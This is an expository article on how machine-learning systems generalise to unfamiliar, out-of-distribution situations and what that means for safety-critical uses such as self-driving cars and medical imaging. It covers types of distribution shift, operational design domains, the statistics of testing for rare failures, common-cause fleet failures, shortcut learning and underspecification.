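# Generalisation to unfamiliar situations and the use of learned systems in safety-critical settings

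## What counts as an unfamiliar situation, and the claim at issue

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a system built from examples to perform well on cases outside those examples. Engineers collect inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to those answers, so no one writes the system's rules by hand. Such systems already steer cars and read medical scans, and engineers want to use them in power grids, aircraft and factories. Many researchers think the main weakness holding back this wider use is that the systems do very well in conditions like those of their training but can fail badly, with little warning, in conditions that differ.

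A car's camera system might label each image "clear road" or "obstacle ahead". Its developers film several hundred hours of driving in dry weather, and people mark the right answer on every image. The developers train the model on most of this footage (the training data) and set the rest aside as test data. If the model labels 99% of the test images correctly, that is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the same roads in the same weather, but very weak evidence of its accuracy in rain.

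Here x is an input, y is its right answer, and P(x, y) is the probability that the pair occurs. Together these probabilities form a distribution, which describes the range of situations and how often each occurs. Training minimises the average error over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Developers care about the expected error in use, E[L(f(x), y)]. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average approaches this expected error as n grows, provided that P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y). If the two distributions differ, more examples of the same kind only bring the average closer to the expected error under P_train, rather than the expected error in use.

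Researchers call data in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. "Unfamiliar" here means OOD, which is a stronger condition than "unseen". *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. A new UN document is unseen but in-distribution, while a chatty request from a member of the public, with shorter sentences and different vocabulary, is OOD.

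### How conditions in use can differ from the training data

The joint probability of an input x and its answer y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. The standard names for types of distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same: P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x). Suppose 1% of the camera's training images show a wet road, and the car then moves to a city where 30% of its images do. A pedestrian in the rain is still an obstacle, but the model was trained on few such images.

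Label shift is a change in P(y), how often each answer is correct, while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, the car might start driving near a school, where obstacles are far more common but look the same as before. The best interpretation of an ambiguous image depends on how common obstacles are. Suppose a dark shape appears four times as often in images with an obstacle as in images without one. If obstacles occur in 1% of images, the shape is an obstacle about 4% of the time, but if they occur in 20%, it is an obstacle half the time. A model that learned the 1% rate will underestimate the probability of an obstacle near the school.

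Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P_train(y|x) ≠ P_use(y|x). For example, the people who labelled the footage may have marked birds on the road as "clear", and a new rule then requires cars to stop for them. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, gives a reason why this may be the hardest kind of shift to adapt to: P(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained, on labelled answers, to estimate. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect without new labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same.

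The remaining case is an input of a wholly new kind, for which P_train(x) = 0 and P_use(x) > 0. If the developers filmed no rain, the first wet road is such an input. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that in the rainy city each wet image would count thirty times. With no wet images, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to weight. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives a proof-oriented treatment in which the usual measure of change in P(y|x) is also ill-defined wherever training inputs and later inputs do not overlap. The data cannot show whether the right answer stayed the same for an input that never occurred in training, so claiming that it did is an assumption.

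New inputs come in two sorts that call for different responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes new categories, such as a bicycle for a system with no "bicycle" label, from familiar categories in new conditions, such as the same streets at night. The first is often called semantic shift, but the field uses its terms inconsistently. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write "semantic (label) shift" for new categories, and Tamang and colleagues write "concept/semantic shift". In the textbook's usage, label shift is a change only in how often familiar answers occur, and concept shift is a change in the answers to familiar inputs.

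For images, it is hard even to say when P_train(x) = 0. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, which makes it hard to define what the training data cover. Whether a new image counts as familiar depends on a judgement about which differences matter for the task. Arjovsky calls the general problem of handling unfamiliar data unsolvable without assumptions, because no learner could succeed on test data unrelated to its training data. Developers can hope only for good behaviour under the changes that actually occur.

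### Safety-critical work, operating limits and fallback

The National Academies define a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Reactors, aircraft and cars are the standard examples. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Automated trading falls outside the definition because its failures cause financial loss rather than physical harm, but it also faces the problem of conditions that change after training.

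Safety engineers have long kept systems out of conditions the systems cannot handle. For automated vehicles, the permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of weather, place and time of day. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only by day on dry freeways. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD in detail, including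 road types, lighting and other road users.

A fallback is the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over when engineers do not want to rely on the learned system. In the EU regulation, fallbacks include the "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a stable stop, and milder measures such as a lower top speed. Reaching the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) is one trigger. Fallbacks are much more useful in some applications than in others, because a car can usually stop but an aircraft in flight cannot.

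An ODD is a written description, so it also differs from a training distribution, which is a property of the footage. The camera's developers can exclude rain by adding a line to the ODD, but they cannot so easily exclude a mattress falling off a lorry on a dry road at noon, because that happens within the permitted conditions. The Commission allows for this by requiring attention to "edge-cases", unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

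### Answering, declining and learning

A system can respond usefully to an unfamiliar input in three ways. It can give the right answer, as when the dry-weather camera still labels a pedestrian correctly in the rain. It can detect that the input is too far from its training for its output to be trusted, and trigger the fallback, which is called OOD detection. Or it can learn from the new inputs as they arrive, so that it labels its hundredth rainy image more accurately than its first.

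Which of these is best depends on the input. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still answers correctly, whereas for a new category they want the model to make no prediction. A food classifier that receives a selfie should reject it, because none of its possible answers is right. Learning on the spot also requires feedback. Feedback from an accident comes too late for the system to avoid that accident, but other feedback sometimes arrives quickly. The National Academies observe that a car's sensors show where a pedestrian actually went within seconds of the prediction.

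Learning can also happen more slowly, with people involved. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, described this process for Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, as an "outer loop" around the system. Detectors pick up something new, people and software collect more data about it, and engineers retrain and revalidate the model. The first car to meet the mattress still depends on its own answer or its fallback, because the loop only protects cars that meet it later.

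### Who makes the claim

The claim that unfamiliar situations are the central obstacle has stronger and weaker versions. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) described a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. A stop sign, for example, may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and drivers should sometimes ignore one, such as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the systems of the time "often brittle" and noted that models trained on Internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed on such cases. They also wanted more than human-level robustness, because groups of people had coped poorly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Their verdict is now five years old, and long-tail robustness was only part of one of their four problem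 areas. The other three were monitoring, alignment (steering what systems aim at) and the safety of the wider setting in which systems are deployed.

The National Academies committee, whose account reflects knowledge at the end of 2024, holds that nobody should trust a learned model on inputs that its training data did not cover, and that current components rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". One of its examples is a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track the human champions won easily. The committee calls the difficulty of anticipating novelty a key challenge for systems in open worlds, its term for environments that nobody has fully mapped and modelled.

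Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, makes the broadest claim. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". He was talking about AI models in general, not safety-critical systems in particular, and he argued from analogy rather than experiment. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said he would expect a gifted student who had practised for 100 hours to have a better career.

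Sutskever's other comparison is with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. He acknowledges that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, so he puts more weight on mathematics and coding, which are too recent for that. People still learn these quickly and reliably, and he infers that they have a better way of learning than models do. Models have changed a good deal in the year since he spoke, and tests of tasks a system has not met, such as the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games, are a more direct check on his claim than the analogies.

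### Three claims in one

None of these sources states the whole claim in its strongest form, which has three parts:

1. Unfamiliar inputs matter more to safety than average performance does.
2. Nobody has yet solved the problem of handling them.
3. Handling them is the key requirement for safety-critical use, rather than one requirement among several.

A reader can accept one of these and reject another. The view that unfamiliar inputs matter more than average performance fits the outlook of safety engineers, who, Dietterich told Frueh, worry about the worst case, while machine-learning researchers look at average accuracy. But the researcher Andrew Lohn has argued that learned systems may fail too often even on familiar inputs. His argument gets some support from the National Academies' own comparison of 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the error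 rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same collection effort as its training photographs, so distribution shift explains little of the 3% error. The comparison is loose because one number is a share of photographs and the other is a target for a complete system, but that difference doesn't account for so wide a gap.

Whether the problem is "unsolved" depends on what counts as handling an input. If the system must answer correctly whatever happens, the problem has no solution, for the reason Arjovsky gives. If a safe stop is enough, a car that pulls over when it rains has handled the rain. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, contrasted safety engineers, who restrict the domain until the system performs well enough, with machine-learning researchers, who try to build models that work everywhere. Restricting the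 domain could make a system fit for use without any advance in generalisation, but only as far as people can list the conditions in advance and the system can detect that it has left them. The committee doubts that existing methods detect this well.

The third part of the claim, that generalising to unfamiliar situations is the key requirement, has the least support from the sources usually cited for it. The National Academies list ten research gaps, and the finding they call most important is the divide in methods and culture between machine learning and safety engineering. Some of the ten gaps are versions of the generalisation problem, such as the need for models that stay robust when the distribution changes, methods that catch a model relying on accidental correlations, and confidence estimates that hold up after deployment. Others are separate problems, since even if a large network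 generalised as well as a person, engineers would still lack a way to verify it formally or trace its errors to their causes.

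## Why rare failures can outweigh average performance

The first part of the claim, that unfamiliar inputs matter more to safety than average performance does, is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Call each occasion on which a system has to act a demand. Let u be the share of demands that are unfamiliar, q the probability of failure on a familiar demand, and r the probability of failure on an unfamiliar one. The overall failure rate is then

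p = (1 − u)q + ur

Suppose that 99.9% of demands are familiar and the system fails on 1 in 10 million of them, while the other 0.1% are unfamiliar and it fails on 1 in 100 of those. In a billion demands, it fails about 100 times on the 999 million familiar ones and 10,000 times on the 1 million unfamiliar ones. About 99% of the failures come from a thousandth of the work, although the system succeeds 99.999% of the time overall. Halving each number in turn gives:

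| Change | Failures per billion demands |
|---|---|
| None | 10,100 |
| Halve the failure rate on familiar demands (q) | 10,050 |
| Halve the failure rate on unfamiliar demands (r) | 5,100 |
| Halve the share of unfamiliar demands (u) | 5,100 |

Developers can reduce u by training on a wider range of situations or by tightening the operational design domain.

The conclusion depends on a very low failure rate in familiar conditions. If the system failed on 1 familiar demand in 1,000, familiar demands would cause 99% of its failures, and its developers would do better to work on those first. But frequent failures show up in testing and developers fix them, so unfamiliar demands tend to cause a larger share of the remaining failures as a system improves.

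Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Multiplying each term of the sum by the average harm of that type of failure turns the failure rate into a risk. If a failure in an unfamiliar situation does ten times as much harm as one in a familiar situation, the unfamiliar thousandth of situations accounts for 99.9% of the risk. If a familiar failure does a hundred times as much harm as an unfamiliar one, the two groups contribute about equally.

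*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied such weights to a wearable sensor that recognises its wearer's activity. Of 1,674 recordings, 8.0% showed someone climbing stairs and 7.3% showed someone falling forwards, so both activities had fewer than the 150 recordings the example required. With a weight of 0.6 for stairs and 1 for falls, falls became the larger gap, at 0.073 against 0.048. The weights were only illustrative, and in a real case people would probably argue mostly about which weights to use.

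### Why testing misses the tail

Developers do not know q and r, so they have to estimate failure rates from tests. A random test of 10,000 demands would contain about ten unfamiliar ones, and the example system would have a 90% chance of passing it without a failure.

That clean result is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean demands, that bound is 3 in 10,000, about thirty times the example system's actual rate. Even 300,000 clean demands would include only about 300 unfamiliar ones, enough to show that r is below about 1 in 100. Developers can add unfamiliar cases on purpose, but only of kinds they have thought of.

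*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Even one death would increase the required distance. If the cars' death rate were similar to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If they were really 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a difference. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries would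 take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Fleets have grown well beyond 100 cars since then. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported more than 200 million real-world miles in August 2026, so 275 million is no longer an unrealistic distance. But adding up miles assumes that the driver and the roads stay the same. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, called the RAND calculation dated for this reason in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a post to a mailing list on system safety. He pointed out that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. There is also no single human death rate to match. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts it at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States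 and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show that it matches the US rate, and nearly 580 million to show that it matches the UK rate.

Developers would also like to know how likely a system is to meet a kind of situation that their tests have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If f₁ kinds occur exactly once among n observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about f₁/n. This works because a randomly chosen observation has probability f₁/n of being the only one of its kind, and the next observation is in almost the same position relative to the n already collected. If a car logs 10,000 road events and 200 kinds of event occur only once, the chance that the next event is of a new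 kind is about 2%. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing and used the inverse of this probability as the expected number of further tests needed to find something new, which would be 50 events in the car example.

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues extended the idea from kinds with no examples to those with too few. They found that about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples, both in sensor data and in the records of 275 hospital admissions, and concluded that this is a general property of machine learning in use. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because sorting 275 patients by detailed diagnosis will leave most diagnoses with only a few patients, whatever the model. In another data set, the share in kinds with too few examples rose when they divided the same recordings into 44 and then 78 kinds instead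 of 14.

Developers also check such estimates repeatedly and stop testing when the number looks good, which invalidates an ordinary 95% bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler gains a little on each test that reveals no new kind of failure and loses more on each test that does. If the chance is still above the threshold, the gambler has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20 times the original stake, so a developer can stop testing once the gambler reaches that amount. In a trial on records of coding agents (AI systems that write and change software), with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure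 was below 10%, which is still a lax threshold for safety-critical work.

Neither method measures how bad the unseen failures are. The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates the danger with an invented example in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). Someone estimates the average of a trillion numbers by sampling them. The first ten are mostly 1s and 2s and average 100. About once in a thousand draws, a number near 1 million appears, which raises the average to about 1,000. Once in a million draws, 10 billion appears, which raises the average to 10,000. The average stays there until the sample reaches a billion, when 100 trillion appears and raises it to 100,000, the true value.

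Levesque describes a hypothetical technology meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulated years, the technology seems to kill 10,000 people a year on average, but the true average is 100,000. He built the example so that each kind of event is a thousand times rarer than the last and kills ten thousand times as many people. Car crashes are different because a single crash can kill only so many people, so the average eventually settles. Li and colleagues state more generally that if an event too rare to detect can do unbounded harm, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm.

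Rare failures can also make testing ineffective when none of them is catastrophic, if there are enough different kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Suppose a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average, and engineers fix each kind perfectly after it first appears. That initial rate could come from 1,000 kinds of surprise that each occur once in a million miles, or from a million kinds that each occur once in a billion miles. After a million miles, the rate would have fallen by 63% in the first case but by only 0.1% in the second.

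Nobody knows which case is closer to real roads. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the field had no rigorous definition of its long-tail problem, even after millions of test miles. Koopman, in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, thinks the tail may be too heavy for anyone to collect enough of it. He compares training data to the results of a million lottery tickets, which would almost certainly not include the grand prize, and writes that "Risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems." However, he defines edge cases so broadly that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by the car counts as proof that it met something it was under-trained on. Edge cases then cause nearly all failures by definition, so counting failures cannot test whether unfamiliar inputs are the main problem.

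Some researchers estimate how often rare failures will occur by extrapolating from more common events. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one formula to human and automated driving on several continents, including rare safety-critical events, and simulations based on it give crash rates consistent with real ones. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the statistics of extreme values to predict behaviour over billions of queries from much smaller tests, provided that the kinds of queries stay the same. Both methods assume that rare events follow the same pattern as more common ones, which may not be true of failures with new causes.

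### When every copy fails at once

The calculations above treat failures as independent, which is a poor assumption when every car in a fleet runs the same software. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, an average of one car fails per day. If the failures are independent, more than five cars will fail on only about one day in 1,700. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, no cars fail on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is the same, but an emergency service that can handle five crashes a day would be overwhelmed.

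A shared flaw also undermines the rule of three. This fleet would have a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. Applying the rule to those 3.65 million car-days would put the failure rate below 1 in 1.2 million per car per day, but the actual rate is about 120 times higher. Because the cars are copies that fail together, a year of driving provides only 365 independent trials.

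Engineers call these common-cause failures. Koopman and Widen note that putting one computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet learn from each car's experience but also creates a source of such failures. Their examples include a faulty software update, an overloaded mobile network and a power cut that disables traffic signals. A power cut puts every car in a city in an unfamiliar situation at once, and Koopman adds that cars that fall back on asking a remote person for help would all ask at the same time. Human drivers vary more, which Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, says gives some protection against a whole fleet failing but also makes it impractical to test every driver in depth. A thorough test of one copy of a program, by contrast, covers every copy.

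### Safety integrity levels and Lohn's objections

Safety engineers express how much failure they will tolerate as safety integrity levels. Lohn collected the approximate rates for several industries, and the extremes are:

| Standard | Strictest level | Least strict level |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation software (DO-178C) | 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 10⁻³ per hour |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
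| General industry (IEC 61508), occasional use | 10⁻⁴ per use | 10⁻¹ per use |

The rates are only a rough guide, because engineers can quantify the likelihood of random hardware faults but not of software errors. The levels also apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts. Two independent components at the second-lowest automotive level, B, can together meet the strictest level, D, but two models trained on the same data may not be independent.

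Carmakers set the safety integrity level for each hazard by rating its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. For a life-threatening hazard that is difficult or impossible to control, the level is D if the situation is common but only A, the lowest, if it is very rare. This makes sense for a single hazard, but when there are many different rare situations, each can get a lenient target even though together they account for most of the total risk.

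Lohn used these levels to challenge the usual description of AI as brittle, meaning that it works well within some bounds and breaks outside them. He argued that neither part is clearly true. Against the first part, he noted that the best image classifiers in 2020 got more than 1 in 100 ImageNet photographs wrong, even with five guesses per photograph. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so to fail at most once in 1,000 hours, aviation's lowest level, it needs an error rate below about 1 in 36 million. The lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter.

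This calculation is too severe because it counts every wrong label as a system failure. A car sees the same pedestrian in dozens of consecutive images and can usually miss one without harm. But the errors in those images are related, so each image is not an independent chance to recognise the pedestrian. Even with generous allowances, the gap of several orders of magnitude supports Lohn's claim about the components of his time. It also reverses the result of the arithmetic at the start of this section. If a system fails on 1 in 100 familiar demands and a thousandth of demands are unfamiliar, then even failing on every unfamiliar one would account for only about 9% of its failures.

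For the second half, he took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths: three kinds of blur, three kinds of visual noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch hiding part of the picture, and many small patches hiding about the same area. Five standard networks then labelled the degraded images without retraining. Accuracy often fell gradually, though at different rates, and under one kind of blur it levelled off far above chance. Every network did worse with many small patches than with one large one. The two oldest networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were comparatively stable under changes in brightness, while Inception and Xception were comparatively stable under noise. Describing an image model as "robust" therefore means little without specifying the type of disturbance.

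Lohn did not test people on the same images, but he cited a comparison of the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 with people. On clearly read news text, the recogniser got 3.1% of words wrong and people got 5.0% wrong. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6% wrong and people got 11.8% wrong. Lohn called the recogniser's decline in accuracy gradual and comparable with the human one, but its error rate rose about sevenfold, while the human rate rose just over twofold.

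His results are good evidence against the idea that a network collapses as soon as conditions change, but weaker evidence that networks are safe. All ten degradations vary by degree and leave the object and its correct label the same, so they do not cover a new kind of object or a new combination of events. Average accuracy over 1,000 photographs can also decline smoothly even if the network fails suddenly on each one, provided different photographs fail at different strengths of degradation. Finally, a seemingly gentle decline in accuracy can mean a huge increase in failures. Going from 99.99999% to 99.9% multiplies them by 10,000, which is serious by the reliability targets in his first objection.

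Lohn proposed grading inputs from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD", estimating how often each grade occurs, and requiring a level of performance for each. This is the weighted sum with more terms. Certifiers could check a system against these requirements if they could estimate the frequencies, but those are hard to estimate, as they are in testing.

### Does lower total harm settle the question?

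One objection is that expected harm is itself an average, so if an automated system causes less total harm than people do, society should use it, however strange its remaining failures are. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin applied this reasoning to Waymo's safety record, according to CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). He argued that the lower rate of serious crashes after about 100 million miles looks like the kind of early result that leads researchers to stop a drug trial because the treatment works. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compared this with a competing medical argument, that people dying of cancer during a drug trial is a poor reason not to hold the trial. He found both arguments compelling.

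In principle the reply is right, and the arithmetic in this section relies on it. Rare failures matter because they add to the total harm, and if that total is really lower, their being rare or strange does not make them any worse. But the earlier examples give reason to doubt that a good record implies a low total. That inference is safest when each failure does limited harm, failures are independent and many have occurred, which roughly describes ordinary car crashes. It is much weaker when one event could do more harm than everything in the record.

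Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars must reduce total harm to be allowed on the road, but argue that this is not enough. Part of their argument is that safety comparisons can mislead. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a fleet can beat the average driver just by using safer roads. New cars may also owe their advantage to automatic emergency braking, and the same car might be safer with a human driver. These points call for like-for-like comparisons but don't challenge Slotkin's principle.

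The rest of their case is about who gets hurt, and it does conflict with the principle. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject this result, and they object to moving risk onto people who are already vulnerable. Someone who counts every death equally would still prefer the halved total, but could agree that the pattern is useful information, since a cluster of similar deaths probably has a cause that engineers can find and remove.

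The total is also unavailable when the decision has to be made before the system is used. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another participant gave airliners as an example. Regulators can see from past statistics that most large types have had low accident rates, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers.

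## How learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs

Before approving a system for service, certifiers need to know how it might fail in conditions its tests did not cover. In learned systems, several causes of failure come from training, and each calls for different precautions.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose a lung disease from scans, and half of its patients have the disease. The model can use two cues. One is a shadow on the lung, which agrees with the correct diagnosis 75% of the time in every hospital. The other is a mark on the image that identifies the scanner. The training hospital uses its portable scanner mainly for very sick patients, so that scanner's mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. A second hospital uses its portable scanner mainly for routine check-ups, so the mark agrees only 5% of the time there. The mark is a shortcut, a feature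 that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

Let y be the diagnosis, c the shadow and s the mark, each equal to +1 if it indicates disease and −1 if it does not. The model computes a score z = w_c·c + w_s·s and converts it to a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. At first, each weight changes in proportion to the average of y times its cue. That average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the shadow and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the mark, so the mark's weight grows almost twice as fast. If the two cues err independently, training ends with w_c = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 and w_s = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

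Because 2.94 is larger than 1.10, the score always has the same sign as the mark. The shadow only changes the model's confidence, which is 98% when the two cues agree and 86% when they conflict.

| Rule | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 95% | 5% |
| Shadow alone | 75% | 75% |

At the second hospital, the model's average confidence is about 90%, although 95% of its answers are wrong. Testing it on new scans from the training hospital would not reveal the problem, and training it on more of those scans would only estimate the same weights more precisely. The model is the right one by the standard used in training, because relying on the shadow instead would have raised its error rate at the training hospital from 5% to 25%.

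In Arjovsky's version with continuous quantities, a model predicts a number Y from its cause X₁ and one of its effects, X₂ = βY + noise. When β is 10, the best formula for the training data gives X₂ ten times as much weight as X₁. If β then changes to −200, the predictions have the wrong sign and are about 20 times too large.

A model can learn a shortcut even when the true cue is more reliable. Arjovsky gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. Shape always identifies the animal, while background does so only 80% or 90% of the time, so with unlimited data a model that minimised average error would rely on shape. But a network with more parameters than training examples can classify most of the training photographs by background and memorise the exceptions, and Arjovsky notes that such networks tend to learn the unreliable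 feature.

Shortcuts also get into data through people's judgements. One skin lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. In practice, such a classifier would often be used on lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

The data at the training hospital favoured the shortcut, but sometimes the data do not favour any one solution, and minor details of training determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

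Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions, as a standard model of an epidemic shows. In this model, β is the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they reveal only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5% with the second. A program that fits the early data perfectly could return either pair, depending on where its search began.

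To find out whether the same thing happens in large networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a shared starting point. They tested all 80 copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation across copies.

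| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. A developer who chose the copy with the best test score would therefore be choosing its performance on pixelated images more or less at random. All 50 copies lost more than 50 percentage points on these images, though, and a better seed would have recovered only a few of those points. Underspecification explains why models with equal scores can perform differently on unfamiliar inputs, but most of the drop in accuracy must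 have another cause.

The larger model, BiT, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its accuracy varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on these 287 photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test, and the sample sizes did not easily explain the difference. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed noticeably on the fifth.

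The researchers also tested BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the versions varied widely in how closely their associations between professions and gender matched US employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Some had learned a much stronger stereotype as a shortcut than others.

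### High confidence far from the training data

A fallback can protect people from such errors if the model's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type of network, instead rises far enough from the training data. The units in a ReLU network output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They divide the space of possible network inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the network's input.

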